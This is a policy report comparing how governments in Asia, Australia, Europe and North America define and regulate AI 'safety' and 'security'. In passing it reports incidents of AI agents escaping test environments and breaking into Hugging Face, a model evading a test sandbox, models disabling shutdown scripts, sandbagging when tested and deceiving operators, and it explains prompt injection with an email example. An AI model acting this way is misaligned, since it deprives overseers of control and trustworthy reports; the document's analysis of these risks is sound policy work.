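### Australia gave the two words to different departments

Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 assigned "safety" to a new AI Safety Institute in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. In *Keep Australians safe*, a chapter of the plan, the department gave the institute two subjects. "Upstream AI risks" are model capabilities, and ways of building and training AI, that can cause or worsen harm. They include system risk and the capabilities that make misuse possible. "Downstream AI harms" are the "real-world effects" on people once an AI system is in use, and can be of any kind, including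 discrimination.

The same chapter lists "AI security" separately and assigns it to the Department of Home Affairs, the intelligence agencies and the police. Their work covers critical infrastructure and includes a group on AI and synthetic biology. Officials also asked national security agencies to work with foreign partners on the prospect of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most tasks. The safety institute's budget therefore leaves out some of Australia's spending on the most serious risks.

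Despite the division, the institute still worked on system risk. By July 2026 it was working with the national science agency, CSIRO, on alignment and with the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, on the risks of interacting AI agents. In a speech that month, the assistant minister Andrew Charlton warned that models were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way" (Weatherall, 2026, *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*). The institute's head, Kate Conroy, planned to cover both frontier risks and immediate harms, especially to marginalised people.

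Australia's AI Safety Institute has since restated its remit. Its *About us* page lists three goals: to test new models and applications, to support regulators, and to shape AI development and international rules in Australia's interests. It defines "AI safety science" as research on ways to "measure, understand and shape the behaviour of AI systems" and on their effects on the wider world. This definition covers system risk, but its reference to wider effects is broad enough to include almost everything else.

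Other Australian officials were also using "AI safety" to refer to social harms. On 21 July 2026, a week after the report of Charlton's speech, the government announced what *Government's AI safety priorities announced* (GovTech Review, 2026) called a series of AI safety priorities. These included privacy, workplace safety and consumer protection, with retail "surveillance pricing" as one example.

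### A security partnership with a safety institute

Britain and Canada have signed several agreements on AI since 2024, and their wording has changed. In May 2024, the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) announced joint work on "AI safety" by the two countries' AI safety institutes, although Canada's did not open until November. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That December, the Government of Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom strengthen ties on quantum and digital infrastructure* (2025) referred to the countries' "respective AI safety and security institutes".

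On 13 October 2026 the two governments announced a "renewed AI security partnership" between the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they agreed to:

- share information on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, on evaluation methods and on good practice
- explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations
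- develop compatible AI security standards and look for areas where international ones are needed
- pass sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States
- share lessons on making their societies and economies more resilient.

The institutes worked together on system risk despite their different names. In July 2025, five months after the British renaming, Canada's institute joined the British one in funding alignment research. The Government of Canada (2025) presented the partnership as a way to make AI systems more reliable. Most of the activities in the 2026 agreement would also fit under either name. Testing whether a model can evade its operators, for example, involves the same work at both institutes.

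The word "security" may matter more for the standards. If the two governments mean protection from deliberate attacks, the standards could leave out a model that malfunctions or pursues an unintended goal. The standards could cover those problems too if the governments use the broader meaning that Gekker and colleagues found among some practitioners. The announcement does not make clear which meaning they intend, and it mentions neither bias nor alignment. The intelligence channels also fit the language of security, but models had become much more capable since 2024, which alone could explain why officials wanted a secure way to share reports.

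Governments sometimes describe the same agreement in different words. In May 2026 Britain and Australia signed a memorandum, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources announced in its *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The UK government presented it as a pact on AI security risks, and its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, singled out cybersecurity. Australia's agreement with Canada uses "AI safety", but the department lists much the same activities for it: exchanging information, joint research and work on evaluation.

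Advisers recommend this kind of adjustment for dealings with Washington, where "AI safety" has become politically contentious. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* advises Europeans to present joint projects as work on catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, children's safety or privacy. It argues that the two sides agree more on these specific problems than the dispute over the word suggests. Following this advice could weaken work on system risk, because "catastrophic risk" can include loss of control but the other three labels mostly do not. A diplomat who picks the easiest label may end up with a project on something else. The titles of joint statements also deserve little weight, since officials may have chosen them to suit the other side.

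### Who can compel a company

Of the four, only the EU can already enforce its definition of frontier AI risk against companies. A company that refuses to sign the voluntary Code of Practice must still assess and reduce systemic risks under the AI Act, and the Commission can fine it if it does not. France's institute, INESIA, supports the regulators who apply the Act. Canada's institute funds research, tests models and issues guidance. The Canadian government planned to pair it with an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but the bill lapsed in January 2025. Australia's institute advises ministers and regulators, who enforce existing laws on privacy, consumer protection and discrimination.

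Australia plans to go further. On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced "mandatory" safeguards and a new AI safety regulator. According to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), companies would have to report AI security breaches and submit frontier models to independent checks. The announcement followed a series of hacking incidents, including an OpenAI model's breach of an Australian government website. Less than a year earlier, the government had described its existing, largely technology-neutral laws as a strong foundation. The official word was "safety" throughout, so the incidents explain the new powers better than any change in terminology does.

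A regulator can have legal powers but too few staff to use them. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU Code urged the Commission to enlarge the AI Office's safety unit and hire more technical specialists. They recommended as a model Britain's AI Security Institute, which "does not even have regulation to enforce" but had recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attributed its recruiting success to higher pay, faster hiring and in-house headhunters.

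## The wording in China

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either safety or security, so a foreign reader who sees only an English translation may misunderstand what China plans to regulate.

### One clause, translated twice

On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, announced plans for new AI legislation. One aim, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported it, was to

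> 建立覆盖人工智能全生命周期的安全标准和伦理准则

Two translations are equally correct:

- "establish **safety** standards and ethical norms that cover the whole life cycle of AI"
- "establish **security** standards and ethical norms that cover the whole life cycle of AI"

"AI safety" suggests testing how a model behaves, such as whether it invents facts or ignores an order to stop. "AI security" suggests protecting data, chips and networks from intruders. The two require different skills, so a company that prepared for the wrong one would not have the staff it needed.

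Wang's other remarks fit both versions. According to Eastmoney's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对 共研安全治理标准* (2026), Wang said that several AI *anquan* incidents had occurred around the world that year, and called on countries to share notices of vulnerabilities. "Vulnerabilities" is a computer security term. But in one incident, in July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *Anquan* covers both OpenAI's loss of control over its agents and the attack on Hugging Face, so a Chinese official can use the word without deciding which of the two mattered.

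The longer phrase in which *anquan* appears often settles its meaning. *Guojia anquan* is national security, and *wangluo anquan* is cybersecurity. President Xi Jinping used *anquan* in two senses at the World AI Conference in July 2026, as CCTV News's *从这些妙喻读懂人工智能时代之问的中国答案* (2026) reported. He called for a firm *anquan* "bottom line" so that AI always stays under human control, and he objected to countries that stretch the concept of national *anquan*. An English translation has to use "safety" for the first and "security" for the second, which makes them look like separate subjects.

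Official English translations of *anquan* are also inconsistent. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reported that the government had issued a "Safety" framework at the opening of "Cybersecurity" Week, although the Chinese names of both contain *anquan*.

### The 2023 rules on generative AI

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to services that produce text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. The measures chiefly use *anquan* to mean controlling content and protecting the state. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security or undermines social stability. Other provisions cover discrimination, privacy and intellectual property.

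A provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people has to carry out an *anquan* assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, much of this assessment tests what the model will and will not write, though the usual English translation, "security assessment", might suggest a search for weaknesses that hackers could exploit.

The cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published detailed requirements for the assessment in February 2024. They list 31 risks, starting with violations of core socialist values, followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringement of personal rights. The last two are inaccurate and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information. Both are malfunctions and therefore system risks as the term is used here, but the list does not include models evading their operators. The provider needs a bank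 of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable to reviewers, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse.

The Measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A laboratory can therefore train and test a model internally without filing anything under these rules, even if the model is far more capable than any chatbot on the market.

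### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 addressed loss of control in a different document, the first AI Safety Governance Framework, which it published in September 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The framework is advisory and has no penalties of its own. It divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those arising from its use, and placed loss of control among the ethical risks of use, along with discrimination and disruption of the social order.

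According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the drafters wrote that they could not rule out that a future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. Such an AI might then compete with humans for control.

The September 2025 revision added a third class, "derivative" risks, for the wider effects of AI on society. It also added the possibility that an AI's intelligence could leap suddenly before it began to seek power, and a new governing principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to an expert commentary on the regulator's website, the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

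TC260 revised the text again a year later. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the three classes, but they do not match the four kinds of risk used in this report.

| Class in the 2026 framework | Examples | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | False answers, models that refuse instructions, poisoned training data, biased algorithms, foreign chip embargoes | System risk, attack on AI, social harm |
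| Application | Hijacked agents, robots that injure people, automated cyberattacks | System risk, attack on AI, misuse |
| Derivative | Damage to social structures, the environment or ethical norms; escape from human control | Social harm, loss of control |

In 2024 the drafters described loss of control as something that might happen one day, but the 2026 drafters treated some of its warning signs as existing defects of models. A box in the 2026 section on inherent risks describes reported cases: a model that altered or disabled a shutdown script so that it could keep working, models that deliberately did worse when they recognised a test, and models that broke out of a test environment and entered real systems. The word *anquan* stayed in the title throughout, so a new label cannot explain the change, and new evidence about models is a better explanation.

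The Chinese text has a nine-page appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. By contrast, all derivative risks together, including escape from human control, take up about two of the eleven pages on risk classification. The drafters also promised to study common rules for catastrophic risks, but named promoting AI innovation as the first priority.

*Anquan* is broad enough here to justify very different kinds of spending. The document lists the danger that "individual countries" will use export controls to cut off chips and software. An official could therefore present either a subsidy for Chinese chipmakers or tests of whether models resist being switched off as spending on AI *anquan*. The official English translation uses "safety" for both, although few English speakers would call a chip embargo a safety problem.

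The internet regulator has since turned part of this into guidelines for AI agents, issued jointly with other agencies in May 2026. The Straits Times reported that developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, and that users should keep the final say over its decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk alongside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities. The phrase probably refers to an agent that goes wrong during a task, a more modest problem than an AI that competes with humanity for power, but some of the same controls would help with both.

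### The Cybersecurity Law and the planned AI law

China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026. A new article on AI commits the state to supporting basic research, algorithms, training data and computing power. It also commits the state to improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring and *anquan* supervision. But the article sets no test for models and no fine for developers who fail to control them. The higher fines in the same amendment are for breaches of existing duties, such as protecting networks.

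Because the article is in a law about *wangluo anquan*, or cybersecurity, a lawyer might translate its *anquan* as "security", but the reference to ethical norms suggests a wider meaning. Legislators didn't have to decide which meaning applied, since nobody's legal duties depended on it.

The law that Wang announced in November could be more specific. Caixin noted that China still had no single national law on AI. Wang promised a comprehensive one, along with separate rules for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. Phoenix's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) adds that companies would get transition periods and regulatory "sandboxes", where they could test new products under supervision. In return, developers and operators would have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities.

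Phoenix linked the announcement to that year's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The incidents may have added urgency, but the plan did not originate with them. In the spring, months before the July break-in, the justice minister, He Rong, said during the legislature's annual session that work on AI legislation would speed up in 2026.

The planning agency uses *anquan* slightly differently from the standards committee. Its international cooperation plan of July 2026, reprinted in Yicai's *事关人工智能，国家发展改革委，最新发布* (2026), has eight parts. The part on *anquan* covers misuse, data governance, shared warnings of cyber threats, and research to make AI more transparent, but does not name loss of control. The plan puts biased algorithms in a separate part on ethics, whereas TC260 lists them as an inherent *anquan* risk. Wang's phrase in November separates *anquan* standards from ethical norms, as the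 plan does. If the new law does the same, ethics committees could end up handling bias while *anquan* testers concentrate on other harms.

### An association in place of an institute

China has no single government body that corresponds to Britain's AI Security Institute. The nearest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese researchers launched in Paris in February 2025, around the time of the AI summit there. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name moves "safety" ahead of "development" and uses "association" instead of "network", which is the more accurate description.

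The association's members include Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry. The association presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes and gives foreign researchers and officials a point of contact. It does not belong to the international network of institutes that Britain coordinates.

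The association is a coalition, not a state testing institute, and its members keep their own employees, budgets and research programmes. It cannot make a company hand over a model. France's INESIA is also a joint programme, but the French government leads it.

Despite this difference, some researchers in China do test for system risk. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published evaluations of frontier models that covered strategic deception and self-replication, as well as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The laboratory could do this work whether or not the association existed, so one could learn little from the association's name and budget about how much such testing China pays for.

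### The *Qiushi* essay

The strongest official language on loss of control came from *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party. On 16 November 2026, three days before Xi met President Trump, it published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, 2026), an essay on the difficulties of governing AI internationally. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

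Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Jacquesthibs (2026) reports his view, with some cautions, in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Readers may take the essay as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy, and it does not call for slowing AI development. Some Chinese readers also understand 智能爆发, the phrase for "intelligence explosion", more loosely as a burst of progress.

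The rest of the essay supports a cautious reading. The warning takes up one sentence, after longer passages on deepfakes, criminals who use AI to attack water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan calls it more alarming than these, but recommends that countries start with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Cooperation on those might build trust but would do little to keep a frontier model under control.

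The essay also accuses "individual countries" of 泛安全化, which means treating too many things as matters of *anquan* and closely resembles what scholars call securitisation. Its targets are export controls and exclusive clubs of allies. Yet an authoritative journal that describes AI as a possible threat to human survival is itself taking the first step towards securitisation. The two positions are compatible if the threat is the technology and the remedy is international cooperation. They also suit China, which wants American chips and a larger say in global rules.

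*Qiushi*'s website repeated the warning on 27 November, when it reissued the section on risks as *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), keeping the sentence about human survival but leaving out the recommendations. In July the website had already published a commentary on the Hugging Face break-in, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, in which Zhong Yan (2026) compared the OpenAI models to exam candidates who climb out of the room and search the teacher's desk for the answers. The commentary quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will escape control entirely. It also quotes the sceptic Yann LeCun, then reports that more and more people see the risk as real.

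Zhong Yan partly blamed the American preference for leaving AI to the market. Criticising a rival over "safety" is easy, so on its own it would be weak evidence of concern. But Chinese models have caused similar problems. In August 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got round the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. A Chinese regulator who takes the commentary seriously therefore has reasons to look at domestic companies as well.

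### What officials write about and what they enforce

Xi's speech, the governance framework, the agent guidelines and the *Qiushi* essay come from different parts of the party and state, and all four call for AI to stay under human control. These calls became more specific as models became more capable. All this is hard to dismiss as a show for foreigners, particularly the technical advice to Chinese developers on how to stop an agent that misbehaves.

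The evidence on enforcement, however, suggests a focus on controlling content. By the end of March 2025, 346 generative AI services had completed their filing with the internet regulator, which requires the assessment that centres on content. In the first stage of a campaign against misuse of AI that spring, the regulator reported dealing with more than 3,500 AI products and removing over 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful content. Rules on labelling AI-generated material followed in September 2025. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang found the same emphasis in the wording of Chinese policy, where "stability" was the word most closely associated with *anquan*.

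These figures probably exaggerate the gap in official concern. Regulators can find and count thousands of fake videos in a month, but a model that escapes its operators is rare, and preventing it may leave nothing to count. Still, officials regularly enforce the rule that a chatbot must pass a content assessment before release, and no comparable licence requires a company to show that its model will not resist being shut down. The Straits Times reported that Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, which is much weaker than requiring them.

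Standards give some support to both views. In August 2026 the industry ministry announced that China had developed nearly 200 key AI standards and that it was organising ethics reviews in several cities (Jiang, 2026, *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查*). But the number of standards is a poor measure of work on system risk. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports that 49 of the 78 are for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing. The other 29 cover general subjects, including data governance and "security and trustworthiness". China has also worked with other countries on an international guideline for generative AI, which Xinhua presents as a response to deepfakes, which are a misuse of AI, and to the "poisoning" of models, which is an attack on AI.

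The filing system could help guard against loss of control. It already gives officials a checkpoint before a public launch, which Britain's institute lacks, and they could add tests for deception or resistance to shutdown without creating a new agency. It would still not cover models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI had not released one of its two models in the July break-in, so a Chinese company in the same position would not have had to file that model.

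The future standards could close this gap if "the whole life cycle" in Wang's announcement includes training and internal testing. That phrase may matter more for work on system risk than the translator's choice between "safety" and "security".

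## The wording in Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India

Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India set up AI safety institutes in 2024 or early 2025. The four governments mean different things by "safety", and only South Korea legally requires the developers of the largest models to manage safety risks.

### Japan borrowed an English word

Japanese shares the characters of *anquan*, 安全, with Chinese, and pronounces them *anzen*. The Japanese government did not use them in the name of its institute, which opened in February 2024. Instead it spelled out the English name in katakana, the script for foreign words: AIセーフティ・インスティテュート. The loanword *sēfuti* covers much more than *anzen* does. Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025) defines AI safety as a "human-centric" state with four parts:

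- "safety and fairness to reduce societal risks", which can be physical, psychological or economic
- privacy protection, to prevent inappropriate use of personal data
- security against risks such as outside attacks that exploit weaknesses in AI systems
- transparency, so that people can verify how a system works and get suitable information about it.

Safety is thus one part of AI safety, and the English version of the guide warns readers about this. The two are easier to tell apart in Japanese, because the institute calls the part *anzensei* (安全性) and the whole *sēfuti*. *Anzensei* means avoiding harm to people's lives, bodies, property and minds, and to the environment.

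Fairness and privacy are mostly about social harm, security is about attacks on AI, and *anzensei* (safety) includes malfunctions that hurt someone, a system risk. Misuse appears in the tests, one of which checks whether a model gives out information useful for terrorism or crime. The definition does not mention loss of control.

The definition is broad because it draws on guidelines for businesses that the Japanese government had already published in 2024. The guidelines listed ten principles for AI, including fair competition and education, and the institute took six of them as the elements of AI safety. It also cited the British institute's founding document to explain societal risks, but its definition of AI safety was much wider than the British one, even though the two institutes shared a name.

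"Secure" can mislead English readers too. Japan led international talks on AI that is 安全・安心, which official translations give as "safe, secure". But *anshin* (安心) means peace of mind, so officials who promise it are promising that people will feel reassured. The guide uses another loanword, *sekyuriti*, for protection from hackers.

### New tests under an old definition

The Japanese institute revised its guide on 7 July 2026, keeping the definition but adding tests for AI agents under the heading "observation and control". Staff collected more than 200 descriptions of risks from 34 publications and decided that the ten existing groups of tests did not cover everything an agent might do.

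One new test checks whether an operator can observe and control an agent that deletes files, gives itself wider access rights or starts a very large computation. Another checks whether an agent leaks information or sends harmful requests to other systems. The aim is to keep agents from acting in ways that depart from their goals. All this is work on system risk, and some of it would help prevent loss of control.

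The institute links its tests of autonomous behaviour to three elements of AI safety (human-centredness, security and transparency), but not directly to *anzensei*, or "safety" in the narrow sense. Someone who looked only under *anzensei* would miss the tests most relevant to loss of control.

The guide is voluntary, and the companies that build or sell an AI system are expected to run most of these tests themselves. *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan from Japan's Cabinet Office for strengthening the institute, concludes that the institute has too few people and too little money to build its own evaluation tools, and has ended up producing only guides for companies. It adds that the institute has not checked models for hidden backdoors or deliberate malfunctions from a national security point of view.

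The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), published a week before the draft plan, gives a more favourable account. It describes a testing tool that the institute released for free in September 2025. The Cabinet Office noted that contractors such as NEC develop such tools and the institute publishes them under its own name. Both accounts can be true, but a government that buys its tests from contractors may struggle to judge a new model quickly.

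Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, wants to expand the country's AI Safety Institute from about 30 people to 200, the size of its British counterpart. Her instruction of December 2025 cited growing anxiety about the safety (*anzensei*) of AI, then told ministers to leave nothing undone on AI security (*sekyuriti*). She apparently saw no conflict in giving safety as the reason for the expansion and security as its goal. The institute acknowledges that "AI security" has no consistent definition, and has held a series of meetings with experts to clarify the term.

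Under the Cabinet Office draft, by the 2028 fiscal year the new staff would test whether AI helps people make chemical and biological weapons, and would evaluate deepfakes and copyright infringement. These are examples of misuse and social harm, not loss of control. To access new models, the institute would rely on companies that have signed cooperation agreements, as Anthropic did in October 2025.

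### A law to promote AI

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which came fully into force in September 2025, is mainly about economic growth. In the official English translation, the purpose stated in Article 1 is to improve people's lives and develop the economy, and the article does not mention safety. The Act sets no specific rules or penalties for AI, as Gujima (2025) explains in a law firm's newsletter. According to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a guide for lawyers, private companies have little to do under the Act except cooperate with the government.

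Article 16 lets officials investigate cases in which AI harms people's rights. The Cabinet Office wants the institute to help with the technical side. Its examples of such cases are deepfakes, violations of intellectual property, and discrimination in education and hiring, but they do not include a model that evades its operators. Officials can investigate a biased hiring program and publish advice about it, but they cannot fine the company under this Act.

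Japan's cabinet adopted a basic plan under the Act in December 2025 and replaced it on 14 July 2026. The replacement, *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), divides the risks of AI into technical, social and national security risks. Its preferred phrase is "Trustworthy AI", and its stated goal is to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". The risks it describes as having grown since December include agents that find a weakness in a computer system, then plan, carry out and revise an attack without help. The plan recommends that companies use frontier AI to find and fix such weaknesses first.

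New models seem to have prompted this emphasis. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* mentions the launch of Anthropic's Claude Mythos as part of the background to the revision. The plan's vocabulary would have allowed the same emphasis in December, so a change of wording does not explain it well.

### South Korea's threshold for large models

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, together with a decree that supplies the details. The Act comes closer than any Japanese law to defining AI safety. Article 12 describes it as a state that protects people's lives, bodies and property from risks connected with AI, and maintains a basis for trust in a society that uses AI. This description covers system risk, misuse and attacks on AI because it doesn't limit the cause of the harm. For example, a person could lose money because a model malfunctions,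 a fraudster uses one or an intruder tampers with one. The reference to trust could also cover social harm.

The duties in the Act are more specific, and depend on the type of AI:

| | High-impact AI | High-performance AI |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | AI that may significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights | AI trained with at least 10^26 floating-point operations, subject to further criteria |
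| Example | A program that screens job or loan applicants | A frontier model |
| Main duties | Human oversight, a plan to protect users, records of safety measures | Finding, assessing and reducing risks throughout the system's life, and handling incidents |
| Kind of risk | Mostly social harm and malfunction | Any, depending on what the company looks for |

A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. A chip that performs 10^15 (a million billion) of them per second would need about 3,200 years to reach South Korea's threshold of 10^26. A data centre with 10,000 such chips would get there in about 116 days, and would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 in less than 12 days. A model trained for a month on these chips would therefore be above the EU threshold but below the Korean one.

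The figure is a running total of operations, as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) makes clear, so a slow computer can cross the threshold if it runs for long enough. Some commentaries have mistaken the figure for a speed, which would make it a limit on a computer's power. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, for example, refers to operations "per second".

Computation is only a rough guide to danger, since developers keep finding ways to get more capable models out of the same number of calculations. The science ministry seems to have recognised this. It combined the threshold with additional criteria based on risk, according to *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a summary of the drafts by the law firm Baker Botts. The summary lists the steps a company must take, such as assessing risks and reporting to the ministry by set deadlines.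 The effect of these steps depends largely on which risks the ministry expects companies to report. The EU's Code of Practice requires its signatories to always assess four specific risks, including loss of control.

*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026, The Korea Herald) reported that Korean officials called the safety duties for frontier AI a world first. The claim is doubtful, because the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had started in August 2025. But South Korea was the first of the Asian countries compared here to make such duties binding on developers.

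The science ministry enforces the Act. Before the Act took effect, the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least a year. The AI safety institute, which is part of a state research centre for electronics and telecommunications, cannot punish anyone. Under Article 12, it analyses risks, studies policy, develops evaluation methods and standards, and works with institutes abroad. It also supports the safety measures that the Act requires for high-performance AI. This connects its work to binding rules, unlike that of the Japanese institute, and gives it a practical reason to study frontier models.

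### Singapore tests products

The Singapore AI Safety Institute describes its work but does not define safety. On its website, it promises to "drive Singapore's AI evaluation and testing work" and to help fill gaps in the science of AI safety. In 2024 the government gave the title of AI safety institute to an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The centre works with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates media and telecommunications.

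The Digital Trust Centre lists four areas of interest: testing and evaluation, safe design and deployment of models, content assurance, and governance and policy. These are activities that could address any of the four kinds of risk, so one has to look at what Singapore tests to see which risks it cares about.

Much of the practical work is assurance, which means giving customers and officials evidence that a product does what its maker promises. In February 2025 Singapore began to match companies that use generative AI with specialist testing firms. The programme had tested 30 applications from 14 sectors when GovInsider published *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*. It covered risks including prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI reads, such as a line in an email telling an AI assistant to forward confidential files. Prompt injection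 is an attack on AI, while a test of whether the assistant answers correctly checks for malfunction, which is a system risk.

Singapore also plans to certify private testing firms. A definition written into a certification scheme could have considerable influence even without a law, because testers would learn to look for the harms on the official list. Testers examine a particular product in a particular use, as Khlaaf and West recommend, so they can check for failures that matter in that use. But testing these products reveals little about whether the frontier model they are built on would resist being shut down.

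Singapore and Japan also led a joint test of whether the safeguards of large language models work in languages other than English, as IMDA announced at the Paris summit in 2025. A model might refuse to explain how to commit a crime in English but do so in another language. This is a safety problem for any country, but a laboratory working mainly in English could easily miss it.

Work on loss of control is more visible in Singapore's diplomacy. In April 2025 Singapore hosted a meeting where scientists drew up the Singapore Consensus, a list of international priorities for AI safety research. It divides the research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. The third includes ways to monitor an AI and intervene when it misbehaves. GovInsider reports that a later two-day meeting drew more than 100 scientists and researchers from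 13 countries. IMDA organised it with support from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit known for warning about extreme risks from AI.

Hosting such meetings costs far less than doing the research. A list of priorities does not oblige anyone to fund them, but it gives a small country influence over what scientists elsewhere study. IMDA's *Redefining AI safety* (2026) describes the national approach as combining research, policy and industry without copying American or European rules.

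The institute depends on companies for access to models. TechNode Global reported that IMDA and Microsoft agreed to study AI agents and exchange findings on "AI safety and security". They and the institute also planned to explore how governments could get trusted access to frontier models. The agreement does not distinguish between "safety" and "security", and either word could describe the planned work.

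### India looks for harm at home

India's governing text on the subject is the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which the information technology ministry (MeitY) released on 5 November 2025. The guidelines place safety under "Safe and Trusted AI", one of the pillars of the IndiaAI Mission, a national programme that also covers infrastructure, skills and application development. The pillar is meant to maintain public trust and support "ethical models and applications tailored to our unique linguistic and cultural diversity". This describes a purpose more than it defines safety, and the harms it suggests are mostly social, such as models working badly in Indian languages or treating some communities unfairly.

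The ministry also argues on economic grounds that, without trust and safety measures, the risks of AI could discourage people from adopting it and undermine the rest of the Mission. Vaishnaw, the minister, has tied safety to inclusion.

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* include loss of control among six groups of risk, according to a summary by Lukmaan IAS, a website for civil service candidates. The other five are malicious use, bias, lack of transparency, systemic risks and threats to national security. But the guidelines also call for assessing risk based on evidence of actual harm in India. By that standard, deepfakes and biased decisions come first, because victims can already report them.

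There is a good case for this, because a government with limited money can help more people by dealing with frauds that happen every day than by preparing for an event that nobody has seen in the country. But evidence of loss of control may come from another country, or come too late. For instance, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. An assessment confined to harm in India might give that incident little weight, even though Indian companies can use similar models.

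Research funding shows the same preference, at least in the examples the government chooses. Construction World's *India Unveils Risk-Based AI Governance Framework* mentions public money for research on deepfake detection, privacy protection and cybersecurity at universities such as the Indian Institutes of Technology. None of these topics is mainly about models that pursue unintended goals.

The IndiaAI Safety Institute has a hub-and-spoke design, in which a central office coordinates the work and universities and other partners do much of the research. This lets India use experts it already has, and one partner can study Tamil speech while another studies medical images. The design also makes the official remit less informative, because the partners' own interests may determine what the institute studies, as they do in China's association of AI laboratories.

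The guidelines make the institute responsible for research, safety testing and drafting standards, but not for enforcement. According to the law firm JSA, that role stays with sector regulators, including the central bank, the securities board and the medical research council. If a bank's lending program discriminates against applicants, the central bank can act. It is less clear who would act if a general-purpose model deceived its operators, since such a model doesn't belong to a single sector. An AI Governance Group, advised by a committee of experts, sets the overall direction and could in principle fill the gap.

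The government has kept to this approach in 2026. In February, its Press Information Bureau again described the guidelines as a balance between innovation and safeguards, and listed the institute among the new bodies that would achieve that balance. India hosted the international summit that month. The network of institutes, to which India does not belong, met alongside the summit and published a text on where its members agree and disagree on evaluating AI.

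### Vietnam and the ASEAN network

Under Vietnam's AI law, which took effect on 1 March 2026, safety covers an unusually broad range of harms. Article 26 bases the country's ethical framework on principles that include preventing harm to "life, health, honour, dignity, and spiritual life", in Việt Nam News' translation, *Law on Artificial Intelligence*. A deepfake that humiliates someone would therefore be a safety matter in Vietnam, even if nobody lost money or was physically injured.

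The same law also prohibits obstructing, disabling or falsifying the means people use to monitor AI systems and intervene in them, according to Viet Law's *Vietnam launches first AI Law*. The ban could apply to an engineer who removes an off switch to avoid interruptions. It protects one of the defences against loss of control, though it does not solve the harder problem of a model that gets round the switch by itself.

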